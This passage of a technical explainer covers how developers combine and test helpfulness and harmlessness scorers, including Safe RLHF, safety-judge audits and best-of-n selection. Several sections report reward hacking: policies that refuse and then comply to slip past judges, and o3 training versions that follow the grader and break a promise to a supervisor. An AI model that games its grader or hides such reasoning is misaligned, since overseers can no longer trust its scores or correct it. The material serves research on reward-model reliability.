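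The large rise in helpfulness on malicious prompts is less alarming than it sounds. The scale gives a bare refusal 1, safety education 2, and a concrete, appropriate alternative 3, so a model can gain a full point by explaining its refusals better, without giving any help with the harmful task. The helpfulness averages also leave out unsafe answers, so the two models' averages cover different sets of answers.

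The safe-completion models' unsafe answers tended to be less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, graders rated 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. On the same prompts, the two models in the controlled comparison were equally safe, but the safe-completion model scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

People who had not seen OpenAI's policy mostly agreed with the automatic graders. Three to five reviewers compared answers to each of 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. In the controlled pair, they rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers as safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. The safe-completion model also gave a third fewer answers that they rated clearly unsafe. They found it more helpful than the refusal-trained model in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%.

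These results are good evidence for the full method, but not for multiplying the scores in particular. The controlled models differed in their example answers as well as in their reward. A model trained on the same examples, with a weighted sum that also gave credit for indirect helpfulness, might have done nearly as well.

### Safe RLHF's cost model and limit

*Safe RLHF* treats harm as something to keep below a limit. Its helpfulness reward model is an ordinary pairwise one. For harm, the team trained a cost model, which gives higher scores to more harmful answers and is meant to put the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero. For a pair in which annotators judged answer W more harmful than answer L, the loss is

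loss = −ln σ(C(W) − C(L)) − ln σ(s_W × C(W)) − ln σ(s_L × C(L))

C is the cost, and s is +1 for an answer labelled unsafe and −1 for one labelled safe. Suppose W is unsafe with a cost of 2 and L is safe with a cost of −1. The three terms are then 0.05, 0.13 and 0.31, which add up to 0.49.

The comparison term ranks the answers by harmfulness, even when both are labeled unsafe. The other two terms set the boundary between safe and unsafe answers at a cost of 0. They are equivalent to comparing each answer with an imaginary one whose cost is exactly 0. An unsafe answer should count as more harmful than the imaginary one, and a safe answer as less harmful.

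A cost model trained only on comparisons, without the label terms, ranked 69.5% of test pairs correctly, but with zero as the cut-off it classified only 55.4% of answers correctly as safe or unsafe. The costs of safe and unsafe answers overlapped so much that no other cut-off would have worked well either. With the label terms, *Safe RLHF* reports 74.5% for ranking and 95.6% for classification in the first round. The comparisons were useful too, because training a policy with a plain safety classifier as the cost improved harmlessness much less.

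The team first wrote down the goal they would ideally have wanted:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and answer y

Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee anything about every possible answer, so they replaced this with a limit on the average:

maximise average helpfulness, subject to average cost + d ≤ 0

The value of d sets how strict the limit on average cost is. It was 0 in the first training round and 3 in the next two, so the average cost in those two rounds had to be −3 or lower.

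To enforce the limit, the algorithm trains the policy on helpfulness minus λ times cost, where λ is a multiplier that changes during training. After each step it updates λ:

ln(new λ) = ln λ + α × λ × (average cost + d)

In the third round, λ started at 1, α was 0.04 and d was 3. Suppose the average cost is −1, which is 2 above the limit of −3. Then ln λ rises from 0 to 0.08, and λ becomes 1.083. If the average cost then falls to −2, it is still 1 above the limit, so ln λ rises by 0.04 × 1.083 × 1 to 0.123, and λ becomes 1.131. Cost now has about 53% of the weight in the combined objective, up from 50%. Once the average cost drops below −3, the bracketed term turns negative and λ starts to fall, which shifts weight back toward helpfulness.

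A limit on the average cost is weaker than a limit on the cost of every answer. Suppose the costs of three answers are 1.4 for A, −2.2 for B and −4.6 for C, which correspond to an 80%, 10% and 1% chance of being unsafe. With a limit of 0 on every answer, the most helpful policy would always give B. With a limit of 0 on the average, it would give A 61% of the time and B 39% of the time, because B's low cost offsets A's high one. With a limit of −3 on the average, it would never give A, and would instead give B 67% of the time and C 33% of the time. Across many prompts, though, very safe answers to easy questions can still offset dangerous answers to others.

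The experiments started from Alpaca-7B, an early instruction-following model, and ran for three rounds. Before the second and third rounds, researchers attacked the latest model and added the successful attacks to the training prompts. Crowdworkers labelled 53.08% of the original model's answers to the evaluation prompts as harmful, compared with 2.45% of the final model's. They also rated the final model as much more helpful. The multiplier explains only part of the improvement, because the process also included new attack prompts and, in each round, fresh human judgements.

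Before training has balanced helpfulness and harmlessness, a model may both refuse a request and answer it. When asked for the ideal murder weapon, the first-round model said it couldn't answer, suggested a small knife or a semiautomatic gun, and then repeated that it couldn't answer. By the third round, the model refused without suggesting a weapon.

A comparison with fixed weights tests the multiplier more directly. The researchers trained policies on helpfulness minus ν times cost, with ν set to 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. The extreme values improved one goal at the expense of the other, and even the middle values of 1 and 2 did worse than the changing multiplier. This supports using a changing multiplier, but a search over seven values is coarse. If λ settles at some value, the policy then trains on an ordinary weighted sum with that weight. The main benefit is probably that the developer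 can choose a meaningful limit and let the algorithm find the weight and adjust it as the policy improves. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses the same update for models that handle images.

### What the high-confidence version guarantees

Training to a limit doesn't ensure that the finished policy respects it, because the algorithm estimates the average cost from the same prompts it trains on. Chittepu and colleagues added a final exam. Their method sets aside some of the prompts, trains a policy on the rest, and then measures the cost of its answers to the prompts it has not seen. From these it calculates an upper bound on the true average cost:

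upper bound = sample average + t × (standard deviation / √n)

where n is the number of test answers and t comes from Student's t-distribution. If the upper bound is at or below the limit, the method returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer might go back to the earlier model.

Suppose the costs of 4,000 test answers have a standard deviation of 4, the limit is 0, and the developer accepts a 10% risk of error. The margin is 1.28 × 4 / √4,000, or about 0.08. A policy with an average cost of −0.10 passes, because its upper bound is −0.02. A policy with an average cost of −0.05 fails even though that average is below the limit, because its upper bound is 0.03. To make a pass more likely, training uses a pessimistic version of the constraint, which adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the average cost.

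The guarantee is that the method will return a policy whose true average cost exceeds the limit no more than 10% of the time, or whatever risk the developer chose. It relies on several assumptions:

- The test answers are independent samples, and there are enough of them for their average to follow a normal distribution approximately. (A different bound avoids the second condition if costs have a known range.)
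- Users' prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as the test prompts. Chittepu and colleagues note that attackers who rephrase their requests would break this assumption.
- The cost model is right about what is harmful. The statistics cover sampling error but not the cost model's own mistakes.

The stated guarantee also no longer holds if a developer keeps retraining until a policy passes the same test, because repeated attempts make a lucky pass more likely.

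Chittepu and colleagues' application of the method has a more basic problem. They trained their cost model only on comparisons, without the label terms that set the zero point in *Safe RLHF*'s cost model. Adding a constant to every cost would leave their training loss unchanged but could make a failing policy pass. Their limit of 0 therefore doesn't clearly separate safe from unsafe, but a developer could use the same test with a cost model whose zero does mark that boundary.

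The main check consisted of 30 runs of the method on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, with a permitted error rate of 10%. No run returned a policy that broke the limit. If the true failure rate were 10%, 30 successes in 30 runs would happen only about 4% of the time, so the result fits the theory. However, every policy passed its test, so the experiment never showed the test rejecting a bad one. With stricter limits on a 3-billion-parameter model, policies trained by *Safe RLHF* broke the limits of −9 and −12, while those trained by the high-confidence version met them. This comparison used only one run at each setting.

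The guarantee still applies only to the average cost, so a policy could pass comfortably while giving dangerous answers to one prompt in a hundred, if its other answers are safe enough. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, a follow-up by Chittepu and colleagues that constrains the whole distribution of costs instead. This is closer to what a developer needs when harms are rare but severe.

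### Choosing a rule

The choice depends first on whether usefulness can make up for the harm. It often can when the harm is a slightly brusque tone or a medical answer with too few caveats, and a weighted sum expresses that directly. For dual-use questions, where a partial answer can be both useful and safe, the product or the log-sigmoid sum works better because neither lets an excellent score on one goal offset a terrible score on the other. No amount of usefulness should make up for helping someone make a pathogen, so the developer needs a minimum harmlessness score that applies to each answer.

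A floor can be hard to train against, because a policy whose answers all fall below it gets no indication of which are closer to passing. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* suggests subtracting a penalty proportional to the shortfall, λ × max(0, floor − safety). This works as intended only if λ is large enough, since a soft floor with a small penalty is in effect another weighted sum. With a floor of 0.95, A scores highest of the three answers if λ is below about 0.43, B if λ is between about 0.43 and 10, and C only if λ is above 10.

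The choice of method also depends on how far the developer can trust the scales. A weighted sum requires a point of helpfulness and a point of safety to be comparable everywhere. A product requires both scores to have a meaningful zero. A floor requires only one point on the safety scale to be right, but that point has to be right for every kind of prompt. If the developer has only pairwise scorers, none of these conditions holds automatically, so scoring each answer relative to a reference is the safest way to begin.

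No rule for combining scores can correct one that is badly wrong. Suppose an unusual phrasing leads the safety scorer to give answer A 0.8 instead of 0.2. A then wins under equal weights, with 0.85, and under the product, with 0.72. The floor of 0.95 still excludes A, but only because the floor is strict enough to exclude B as well. A stricter floor leaves more room for the scorer's errors but causes more refusals, a tradeoff that is easier to justify for a few severe categories of harm than for every request.

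## Testing the scorers before and during training

A developer can begin by testing a scorer on a fixed set of answers, before training any policy against it. This takes little compute and shows whether the scorer can rank answers the policy didn't write. It is much weaker evidence of how reliable the scorer will be once a policy is being trained to raise its scores, so some tests have to continue during training.

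### Benchmarks for reward models

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several right answers. In most areas, each prompt has one good answer and three bad ones, and the scorer is right only if it scores the good answer highest, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time.

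*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) tests whether scorers can detect small errors without being affected by style. In one item about Schrödinger's cat, a reward model gave 4.48 to a correct answer, 4.47 to the same answer with "superposition" wrongly changed to "entanglement", and 4.66 to a longer wrong answer. The benchmark includes each answer in three styles (short, detailed, and detailed with formatting) and compares every good version with every bad one. In the hard comparisons, where the bad answer has the more elaborate style, the reward model with the best overall average was right only 46.6% of the time, slightly worse than chance.

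Scorers do much better on the safety parts. The leading scorers in RewardBench 2 were right on 88% to 97% of its 450 safety items, but on only 35% to 66% of its items on precise instructions. On the 441 safety items in RM-Bench, the top 20 reward models of 2024 averaged between 79% and 96%.

These items are probably easier than most real safety decisions, because the good answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal and the bad answers comply, a difference that is easy to detect. In RewardBench 2, each safety item sets one noncompliant answer against three compliant ones, so a scorer that gave every refusal a high score could do well. The harmless-only models that Tanwar and Atanasova trained come close to doing this. They scored 70% on the RewardBench 2 safety items, but only 12% on the RM-Bench items in which answering is right. A developer should look at those 157 RM-Bench items separately,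 since the average can hide a scorer that nearly always favors refusals. Neither benchmark does much to test choices between a full answer and a careful partial one, like the choice in the pyrotechnics question.

Accuracy is lower on preference pairs from *PKU-SafeRLHF*. *RM-OPD* (2026) reports 58% to 72% for several generative reward models, which write out an assessment before giving a verdict. Unreliable labels may explain part of the gap, since annotators in the related *Safe RLHF* project often disagreed about which answer was safer.

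Label errors also matter when comparing high-scoring scorers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) flagged six questionable safety items in RewardBench 2. One of them labels a refusal to write a *Game of Thrones* script on copyright grounds as correct and harmless fan fiction as wrong. A scorer with 97% accuracy gets only about 14 of the 450 safety items wrong, so six questionable labels are a large number by comparison, and a one-point difference between two leading scorers may not mean that one is better.

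### From benchmark score to trained policy

A reward model's benchmark accuracy is a good guide to how well it selects among finished answers. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 answers to prompts from seven other tests, and the results correlated at 0.87 with the models' RewardBench 2 scores. But none of the seven tests was about safety, so the correlation doesn't show that models with good safety scores select safer answers.

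Accuracy predicts the results of training much less well. Malik and colleagues also trained policies against 17 reward models. Reward models with very low scores produced worse policies, but those that scored between 49.8% and 68.5% on the benchmark gave about the same result. It mattered more whether the reward model and the policy started from the same family of models. Some of the highest-scoring reward models started from a different model than the policy did, and these often failed to improve it at all. Malik and colleagues advise developers to apply a leading reward model's recipe to their own base model instead of downloading the finished network.

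Liu and colleagues found a correlation of 0.55 between RM-Bench accuracy and the trained policies' performance, compared with 0.21 for the original RewardBench, but they tested only four reward models and neither correlation was statistically significant. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports a negative correlation among the top models on the original RewardBench. Benchmarks seem to predict policy performance better when they test the quality the task requires. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) compared 17 reward models and found that a general multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in the trained policies' performance on cultural awareness, while a benchmark of cultural awareness explained more than 60%. By analogy, a developer who wants a harmlessness scorer for medical questions would do better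 to write a few hundred medical test items than to rely on a general ranking.

Equally accurate scorers can produce policies of different quality for at least two reasons. The first is that a scorer can pick the right answer for a bad reason. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy separately against two judges that scored 87.9% and 88.5% on RewardBench 2. The reward rose steadily in both runs, but one policy improved on outside tests while the other got much worse.

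Lai and colleagues then read the judges' written reasons. In their example, a user is upset about a failed presentation, and the judge correctly prefers the sympathetic reply, but only because it has bullet points. A policy trained against this judge would learn to write bullet points. The judge behind the failed run gave unsound reasons for 36.7% of its correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, compared with 20.1% for the other judge. The comparison is confounded because the better judge came from the same model family as the policy, which is itself an advantage. Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, supplied the reference reasons and also decided whether a judge's reasons matched them, so the rate of unsound reasons partly measures disagreement with Gemini.

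The second reason is that some errors hardly matter in training, such as a wrong score for an answer that the policy would never write. Errors on answers it writes often can change its behaviour. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) describes accuracy measures that weight each error by its likely effect on training. These usually predicted the policy's performance better than plain accuracy did, although the correlation was sometimes still weak.

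Larger reward models also seem harder to exploit. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward mainly by writing longer answers, whereas answer lengths stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter one. Again, how easily the reward model could be exploited in this way mattered more than its RewardBench score.

### Calibration

Accuracy also doesn't measure the size of the scores. Multiplying every score by ten would leave the ranking of answers unchanged but make the probabilities implied by the scores far more extreme. Tanwar and Atanasova found a smaller difference in scale. Even when their mixed models ranked a pair correctly, the scores were closer to zero than those of the specialised models. The size of the scores matters mainly for a filter with a fixed cut-off.

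Suppose a judge gives 900 answers a 2% probability of being harmful and another 100 answers a probability of 80%. If it is calibrated, about 18 of the 900 and 80 of the 100 will turn out to be harmful. Suppose the true numbers are 27 and 70, or 3% and 70%. The gaps are 1 and 10 percentage points, and weighting them by the size of each group gives

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.10 = 0.019

Researchers call this the expected calibration error. A value of 0.019 is low, but if the system blocks only the group of 100, it still lets through 27 of the 97 harmful answers, or 28%. Even with perfect calibration, 18 of 98 would get through. Calibration lets a developer predict how many harmful answers will pass at a given cut-off, but not which ones.

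### Errors that grow during training

A test on fixed answers measures the scorer on text that has not been optimised to score well. During training, the policy's answers change in response to the scores, so a scoring error that was rare at the start can become common.

The training objective with the drift penalty shows how large the effect could be. The policy that maximises it multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(score/β), then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the scorer overrates by 0.5 points, all answers would otherwise score the same, and β is 0.1. The flawed answers become e^5, or about 148, times more likely relative to the others, so they make up about 13% of the policy's output. If β is 0.05, they make up about 96%. Training usually stops well short of this optimum, but it still makes the flawed answers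 more common. A test on 1,000 answers from the starting model would contain only about one example of the flaw.

In the classic experiment, published in 2022 as *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used one reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained other reward models to imitate it. When they optimised policies against the imitations, the imitations' scores kept rising, but the stand-in's score rose and then fell. The experiment shows what happens when a policy exploits an imperfect copy of the stand-in, but not how far the stand-in, itself a model, differed from human judgement.

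*DeepSeek-R1* reports a similar result from a production-scale project. In one training run, the reward from the helpfulness model kept rising while the policy's performance on Codeforces, a site for programming contests, fell. DeepSeek attributes this to reward hacking. The fall in coding performance alone can't establish that, because training on general conversation could weaken coding skills even with a perfect reward model. Human ratings of the conversational answers would have been more direct evidence. Still, the case shows that a developer can't judge such a run by its reward curve.

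DeepSeek responded by using the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps. For mathematics, coding and logic, it checked answers with rules and test cases instead of a trained reward model. Harmlessness has no equivalent of a test case, so a developer who trains for it has to rely on a scorer that can be wrong.

### Four stages for checking a safety judge

*Jev-as-a-Reward* (Lee, Moon and colleagues, 2026) sets out a procedure for testing a safety judge before and during training. Its main example is Jev, a commercial judge that receives a prompt, an answer and a fixed question, and returns a probability. The question here is whether the answer meaningfully helps to cause harm.

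The first stage fixes the wording of the question and a confidence threshold. Confidence is the larger of p and 1 − p, where p is the probability of harm. An answer with p = 0.03 has a confidence of 0.97, and one with p = 0.20 has a confidence of 0.80. Lee and colleagues set the threshold at 0.93, the lowest value at which Jev's confident verdicts were at least 95% accurate on 100 labelled answers. Jev's verdict on the first answer is therefore accepted, while the second answer counts as uncertain and could go to a stronger judge. The threshold is rough because it is based on only 100 answers. For the next version of Jev, one or two answers would have moved it to 0.86, so Lee and colleagues keep the old threshold as long as it still meets the 95% standard.

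In the second stage, the developer examines the judge's errors on answers that people have labelled. On WildGuardTest, a public collection, Jev confidently passed 30 of the 267 harmful answers (11.2%) and never confidently flagged a harmless one. A policy could exploit all of these confident errors, because a harmful answer that the judge misses earns a high reward. Jev was well calibrated on these answers, with an expected calibration error of 0.014. Raising the threshold to 0.99 would reduce the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but it would increase the share of all answers needing a second opinion from 19.4% to 63%.

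Lee and colleagues also ran two open guard classifiers on the same answers, with thresholds that left the same fraction uncertain. Llama Guard 3 confidently passed 15 of Jev's 30 misses, and WildGuard passed 16. If Llama Guard's errors had been independent of Jev's, it would have passed about three of the 30 (11%). The classifiers may share training data or habits, or the answers may be hard for any judge. Some of the human labels could also be doubtful, in which case every classifier that disagreed with them would seem to be making the same mistake.

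#### The share and the amount of passed harm

The third stage trains a policy against the judge and tracks the harmful answers that the judge passes with high confidence. Lee and colleagues report the number of these answers as a fraction of all harmful answers, which they call the share, and as a fraction of all answers to harmful prompts, which they call the amount. A separate classifier, Qwen3Guard, labels answers as harmful or harmless and has no influence on the reward.

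The table compares two runs on Llama-3.1-8B. In the first, the reward was Jev's probability that the answer was harmless. In the second, it was 1 if the probability of harm was below 0.5 and 0 otherwise. The numbers are per 10,000 answers to harmful prompts.

| Reward | Steps | Harmful answers | Confidently passed | Share passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | First 50 | 1,030 | 148 | 14% |
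| Probability | 150–299 | 300 | 54 | 18% |
| Yes or no | First 50 | 1,710 | 241 | 14% |
| Yes or no | 150–299 | 1,650 | 393 | 24% |

The share of harmful answers that Jev passed rose in both runs, but a rising share doesn't by itself show that a policy is learning to get around the judge. In the first run, the number of passed harmful answers fell by almost two thirds, and the share rose only because the number Jev could detect fell even faster during training. In the second run, the policy produced more harmful answers that Jev passed, which is the outcome a developer should worry about.

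Lee and colleagues trained 11 policies with the probability reward, using two base models, different training settings and sometimes an extra reward for helpfulness. The amount of passed harm fell in all 11, and the fall was statistically significant in seven. Under the procedure, the other four go to a human audit. When measured with a second reference model, gpt-oss-120b, passed harm fell in 10 of the 11. These were short runs of 300 steps on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, so a longer run or a more capable policy could still start to exploit Jev.

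The amount of harmful output that the scorer passes can also fall because the policy refuses more requests. In the two runs on Qwen2.5-7B with the plain probability reward, the refusal rate on a set of difficult harmless requests rose from 18% to 48% in one run and 77% in the other. A developer therefore has to test for over-refusal separately.

The yes-or-no reward failed in both of its runs, as passed harm rose by 1.5 and 1.7 percentage points. Yet on HarmBench, a standard test of harmful requests, the success rate of those requests fell from 29% for the base model to about 16% for both policies. A developer who looked only at the benchmark would have accepted the reward.

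The likely cause is that rounding discards information. With the probability reward, an answer with a 40% chance of being harmful scores 0.60 and one with a 5% chance scores 0.95, so the policy still learns to prefer the second. With the yes-or-no reward, both score 1. Under the yes-or-no reward, all eight answers received the same score in 92% of the groups of answers to harmful prompts, compared with 70% to 75% under the probability reward, and the policy learned nothing from those groups. Lee and colleagues add that the remaining groups had a much wider spread of rewards, but this probably matters less because the training algorithm divides by that spread. The increase was significant only for medical and mental-health prompts, and only according to Qwen3Guard, so it is uncertain how general the problem is.

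A probability reward isn't safe with every judge. When WildGuard supplied the reward, passed harm didn't change according to Qwen3Guard, but according to gpt-oss-120b it rose in both runs, in one of them from 0.95% to 2.01% of answers. Most of the answers behind the rise opened with a refusal and then gave the user what they had asked for. Qwen3Guard labelled only 18 of 310 such answers unsafe, so a developer using it as the only reference would have missed this fairly obvious pattern.

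#### The human audit

In the last stage, two annotators labelled 200 of the policy's answers, sampled from the end of two runs. The sample included 60 answers that Jev had confidently passed but Qwen3Guard had marked as unsafe or controversial. The final human label was "harmful" for only eight of these 60 (13.3%). Lee and colleagues conclude that the reference models overstate how much harm is passed, by a factor of seven to nine.

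That is reassuring about the level, but the human labels are shaky because agreement between the two annotators was low (Cohen's kappa was 0.21, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). One annotator's view settled the disagreements. If a harmful label from either annotator had been enough, the figure would have been 33.3%. Both annotators never labeled the same answer harmful when Jev had confidently passed it. The errors the judges share therefore seem to be largely on cases that people also disagree about, and a more accurate judge can't resolve those until the developer decides what the policy should be.

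The procedure is cheap to repeat when the supplier changes the judge. Rescoring all 4,324 test answers with a new version of Jev cost 14 cents. The new version confidently missed 29 harmful answers, compared with 30 before, so the update barely reduced the weakness. Lee and colleagues recommend repeating the offline checks after every update, and the training check for any run that uses the new version.

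### Policies that learn what the grader wants

The reward hacking described so far doesn't require the policy to be aware of it. Training reinforces whatever scores well, which is sometimes a refusal followed by a recipe. A capable policy might also learn the more general strategy of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. If the grader rewards what the developer wants, this policy behaves exactly like one that shares the developer's aims, so ordinary tests can't distinguish the two.

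Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to test whether a model follows its grader or its developer. They made two copies of a version of OpenAI's o3 taken from partway through its reinforcement learning. They trained the first copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the second on documents with those preferences reversed. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor. The first copy should break the promise less often than the second if the model follows its developer, and more often if it follows its grader.

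In copies made from an early training version, the one whose grader supposedly rewarded completion broke the promise 40% of the time, and the other did so 24% of the time. With a late version, the rates were 87% and 9%, widening the gap from 16 points to 78. This growth seems specific to graders. Across 14 coding tests, documents that set other authorities against each other, with no grader involved, had an effect that stayed about the same throughout training, which suggests that the gap didn't grow just because later versions absorb such documents better.

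These versions of o3 came from a run without safety training, so the figures don't describe the model OpenAI released. The run also trained for capabilities, and the experiment used no helpfulness or harmlessness reward model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and found no such change.

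Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, offers a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computation, favours strategies that work in many environments. Suppose a developer runs 10,000 updates. A trick that works on only one kind of task gets reinforcement from about 1,000 of them if there are 10 kinds of task, but from only about 100 if there are 100 kinds. The habit of working out what the grader rewards can get reinforcement from all 10,000 in both cases, so variety increases its advantage over narrow tricks. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even if it starts out very rare.

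This is awkward for developers, because adding variety is also the usual way to stop a policy from learning narrow tricks. It limits what the tests in this section can establish, too. A policy that has learned to model its harmlessness scorer should do well whenever something similar is scoring it, but might behave differently when it believes that nothing is. Reading its reasoning may not show whether it would. Late versions of o3 took actions aimed at the grader in about 40% of the transcripts from tests designed to reveal such actions, but wrote about the grader in only about 30%. Google's accidental penalty showed how training can make a model less open about such things.

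### Remedies and the evidence for them

The most direct remedy is to collect fresh labels on the policy's current answers and retrain the scorer on them, so that its training data covers the flaws the policy has begun to exploit. *Safe RLHF* collected new judgements in each of its three rounds, though it didn't test how much they contributed. Retraining can also weaken a scorer's safety judgements. *VERA* (2026) updated a judge on new general preferences, with no data aimed at safety. The 8-billion-parameter judge improved on two simpler training methods in all five other areas of RewardBench 2, but its safety accuracy fell from 81% before the update to 50% after it. A 14-billion-parameter judge fell from 81% to 57%. Fresh labels for a safety scorer therefore need to include safety cases, and the developer should repeat the safety tests after every update, including those meant to improve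 something else.

Using several scorers helps less than it would if their errors were independent. Jev alone confidently passed 30 of 267 harmful answers, and Jev and Llama Guard 3 together passed 15. Adding Llama Guard 3 halved the misses, but a classifier with independent errors would have cut them by about nine tenths. Sending only uncertain answers to a stronger judge can't catch confident misses, because those answers never reach the judge. Sending the confident misses as well might help only a little. The human audit found 10 harmful answers among those that Jev had confidently passed. GPT-4o mini caught none of them, and the much newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 both caught the same one and no others.

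When Lee and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to decide the uncertain cases during training, Llama refused more harmless requests without becoming clearly safer. In the audit, GPT-4o mini had caught seven of the nine harmful answers among the uncertain cases, but it had also flagged 58% of the harmless ones. A second scorer seems more useful as a monitor outside the reward, where its false alarms don't teach the policy to refuse. Monitoring with gpt-oss-120b exposed the trick of refusing and then complying. The monitor's data and design should differ as much as possible from the training scorer's.

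Early stopping limits how long a policy can exploit the scorer's remaining errors. DeepSeek's 400 steps are the best-known example, but that figure is a rule of thumb from one project, and the right number will depend on the scorer, the learning rate and the drift penalty. Developers also need a measure other than the reward to decide when to stop, because the reward keeps rising. Lee and colleagues tested their policies every 100 steps and found large swings. Harmful requests succeeded 73% of the time at step 100, 2% at step 200 and 8% at step 300 in one run with GPT-4o mini as the judge. In one run with Jev's probability, the rate was 1% at step 200 and 15% at the end. Saving and testing several versions is clearly worthwhile, but a developer who picks the best of many on one benchmark should confirm the choice on another.

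A human audit is the only one of these remedies that doesn't depend on another model's judgement, and its main limit is sample size. If one answer in 1,000 is harmful, a random sample of 200 has an 82% chance of containing none. Auditors can find more by reading answers on which the judges disagree, as Lee and colleagues did. But Qwen3Guard also considered two of the 10 harmful answers that Jev had confidently passed to be safe. The answers both judges passed so outnumber the disputed ones that even a tiny rate of harm among them could mean just as many harmful answers. An audit should also sample answers that every judge passed, leaving out most of the plain refusals, which made up about 95% of that group.

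## Choosing among several answers at run time

A scorer can improve a system's answers without changing the policy. Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the policy and returns the one with the highest score. Because the policy doesn't change, it can't learn to exploit the scorer, but selection can still favour answers that the scorer overrates.

Suppose that 20% of a policy's answers to a prompt are good, and that the scorer always ranks good answers above bad ones. The best of 16 answers is then good unless all 16 are bad, which happens with probability 0.8^16, or about 3%. If only 1% of the policy's answers are good, the best of 16 is good just 15% of the time. Selection works well when the policy already produces good answers fairly often.

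A pairwise reward model suits choosing among several answers because all the candidates answer the same prompt, so the arbitrary constant in its scores doesn't affect which one scores highest. A developer with separate helpfulness and harmlessness scorers still has to combine their scores, but can change the weights from one request to the next.

### How far selection moves the policy

Selection changes which answers users see, and KL divergence can measure the change as it does in training. Rank all possible answers to a prompt by score, and let u be an answer's percentile, from 0 to 1. A single sample is equally likely to fall anywhere in that range, while the highest of n samples has a density of n × u^(n−1), which is concentrated near 1. The divergence between the two distributions is

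∫₀¹ n u^(n−1) × ln(n u^(n−1)) du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16, this is 2.773 − 0.938, or about 1.84.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula, which researchers often treated as exact, is only an upper bound. It is close to the true value when the policy is unlikely to repeat an answer among the n samples. If the policy has only two possible answers, both equally likely, the drift cannot exceed ln 2, or about 0.69, however large n is. A policy that often gives the same short refusal probably falls between these two cases.

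Beirami and colleagues also proved that the scorer rates the selected answer above a single answer from the original policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time. The table gives both bounds. Its last column uses the earlier example, in which one answer in 1,000 has a flaw that the scorer overrates and all other answers score the same.

| n | Drift, at most | Win rate, at most | Flawed answers returned |
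|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% | 0.4% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94.1% | 1.6% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98.5% | 6.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% | 63% |

Best-of-n can make an answer at most n times as likely as it was before. Training has no such cap, and in the same example it could make nearly all the answers flawed if the drift penalty was weak. Going from 16 samples to 64 adds at most about four points to the win rate, but it quadruples the compute and nearly quadruples the share of flawed answers.

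### When every candidate is bad

If a user asks for help robbing a bank and all 16 candidates are working plans, best-of-16 returns one of them. The system needs a minimum score and a fallback, such as a refusal or a handover to a person, for when no candidate reaches it. A pairwise scorer can't supply the minimum because its scores have no fixed zero.

Rho and Lee (2025), in *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling*, propose to add one by giving annotators a third choice, which is to reject both answers. Their reward model assigns rejection a score of 0. If the two answers score R₁ and R₂, the probability that the annotator picks the first is

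e^R₁ / (1 + e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With scores of 1 and −0.5, the annotator picks the first answer 63% of the time, picks the second 14%, and rejects both 23%. If both scores are 3 points lower, the annotator rejects both 86% of the time. The Bradley-Terry formula gives the first answer an 82% chance of winning in both cases, so this probability doesn't distinguish a good pair from a bad one.

Even with a meaningful zero, the right threshold depends on the number of samples, because each extra sample is another chance for a bad answer to score above zero by mistake. Suppose nearly every answer to a hard prompt is unacceptable, and 2% of answers score above zero. The chance that at least one does is 28% with 16 samples and 48% with 32. Rho and Lee therefore raise the threshold as the number of samples grows, to keep this chance the same as for a single answer. In their experiment, the threshold was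 0.599 for 16 samples and 0.748 for 32.

Their system generates 16 answers and returns the best if it scores above 0.599. Otherwise it generates 16 more and returns the best of all 32 if it scores above 0.748. If no answer passes, the system can decline to answer. The table compares this with ordinary best-of-32, which counted the best answer as accepted if it scored above zero.

| | Acceptable, accepted | Unacceptable, accepted | Acceptable, rejected | Unacceptable, rejected |
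|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-32 | 1,539 | 210 | 74 | 177 |
| Two batches with higher thresholds | 1,053 | 63 | 548 | 336 |

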